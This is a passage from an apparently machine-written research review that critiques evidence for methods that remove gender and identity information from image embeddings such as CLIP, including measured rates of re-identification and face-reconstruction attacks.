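The protection carried over in three of the four rows. In the other, a transformation fitted on CelebA left identity easier to recognise than no protection at all. This may be a fluke, since the VGGFace2 test has only about 16,000 pairs of different people, and the target rate corresponds to just one or two false matches among them. The CelebA test has about 6,400 pairs, too few to measure the target rate. CLIP's unprotected rate on CelebA also varies, from 19.8% in this experiment to 7.3% in a separate one in the same paper. This much variation makes the successful rows weak evidence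 too.

George and colleagues also argue that identity occupies nearly the same directions in both datasets, because the best-aligned directions have a cosine above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random sets of 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space would typically have a best cosine of about 0.97. The best cosine is also a poor indicator of how well the remaining directions agree.

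The protection normally has to be fitted again for each new encoder, because the same position in an embedding means different things in different networks. The results from He and colleagues don't show whether protection fitted for one encoder works on another, because they fitted LEACE separately for each of their four encoders.

### What else the data reveals

Hiding "Male" leaves other personal information in the embedding. CelebA's 40 labels include "Pale Skin" but no ethnic group, so a test that uses only those labels can't show whether ethnicity is still readable. The PASS experiments on CelebA also don't measure whether identity is still readable. In voice recordings, a classifier could still identify the speaker about half the time after PASS hid gender.

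General image embeddings reveal some information about identity, but less than face-recognition embeddings do. In the CelebA test, the linear attacker recognised about 94% of same-person pairs from ArcFace embeddings, 16% to 20% from CLIP, and 5% to 10% from three other general encoders. A neural network did better than the linear attacker on unprotected CLIP embeddings, reaching 27% with 16 training photos per person.

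After George and colleagues removed the identity directions, the neural network's recognition rate fell below 2%. They suggest that the method may also stop moderately strong nonlinear attackers. But the linear attacker still recognised 12% to 15% of the pairs when the protection came from the same dataset. A neural network should be able to learn anything a linear classifier can, so its low score is probably due to poor training or a badly chosen threshold.

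The researchers also tried to reconstruct faces from single embeddings. With CLIP, three of the four attack methods produced a face that a recognition system matched to the right person in 5% to 7% of cases, and the fourth almost never did. Some of these may be chance matches, because they set the match threshold at the equal error rate, which is lenient. Removing the identity directions made little consistent difference.

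An attacker can recover much more from CLIP's patch features, a list of vectors that describe different parts of the picture. *TrustCLIP* uses these features to guide an image generator. The generated pictures often show the original's layout and the person's pose, expression, skin tone, and apparent gender and age. A classifier for one attribute can't measure this leakage. A generated picture contains no more information about the person's gender than the features do, but it can reveal things nobody labeled, such as the inside of someone's home.

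TrustCLIP trains a small network to make these reconstructions worse while keeping the features useful. On photos of scenes, accuracy at naming the type of place stayed within about one percentage point of the original 83.4%. A retrained image generator recovered slightly more than the one used in training, but much less than was recovered from unprotected features. The protection made less difference against a simpler decoder that doesn't use a diffusion model. On a scale where higher values mean the reconstruction looks less like the original, that decoder's score rose only from 0.36 to 0.45, while the score for the generator used in training rose from 0.22 to 0.80.
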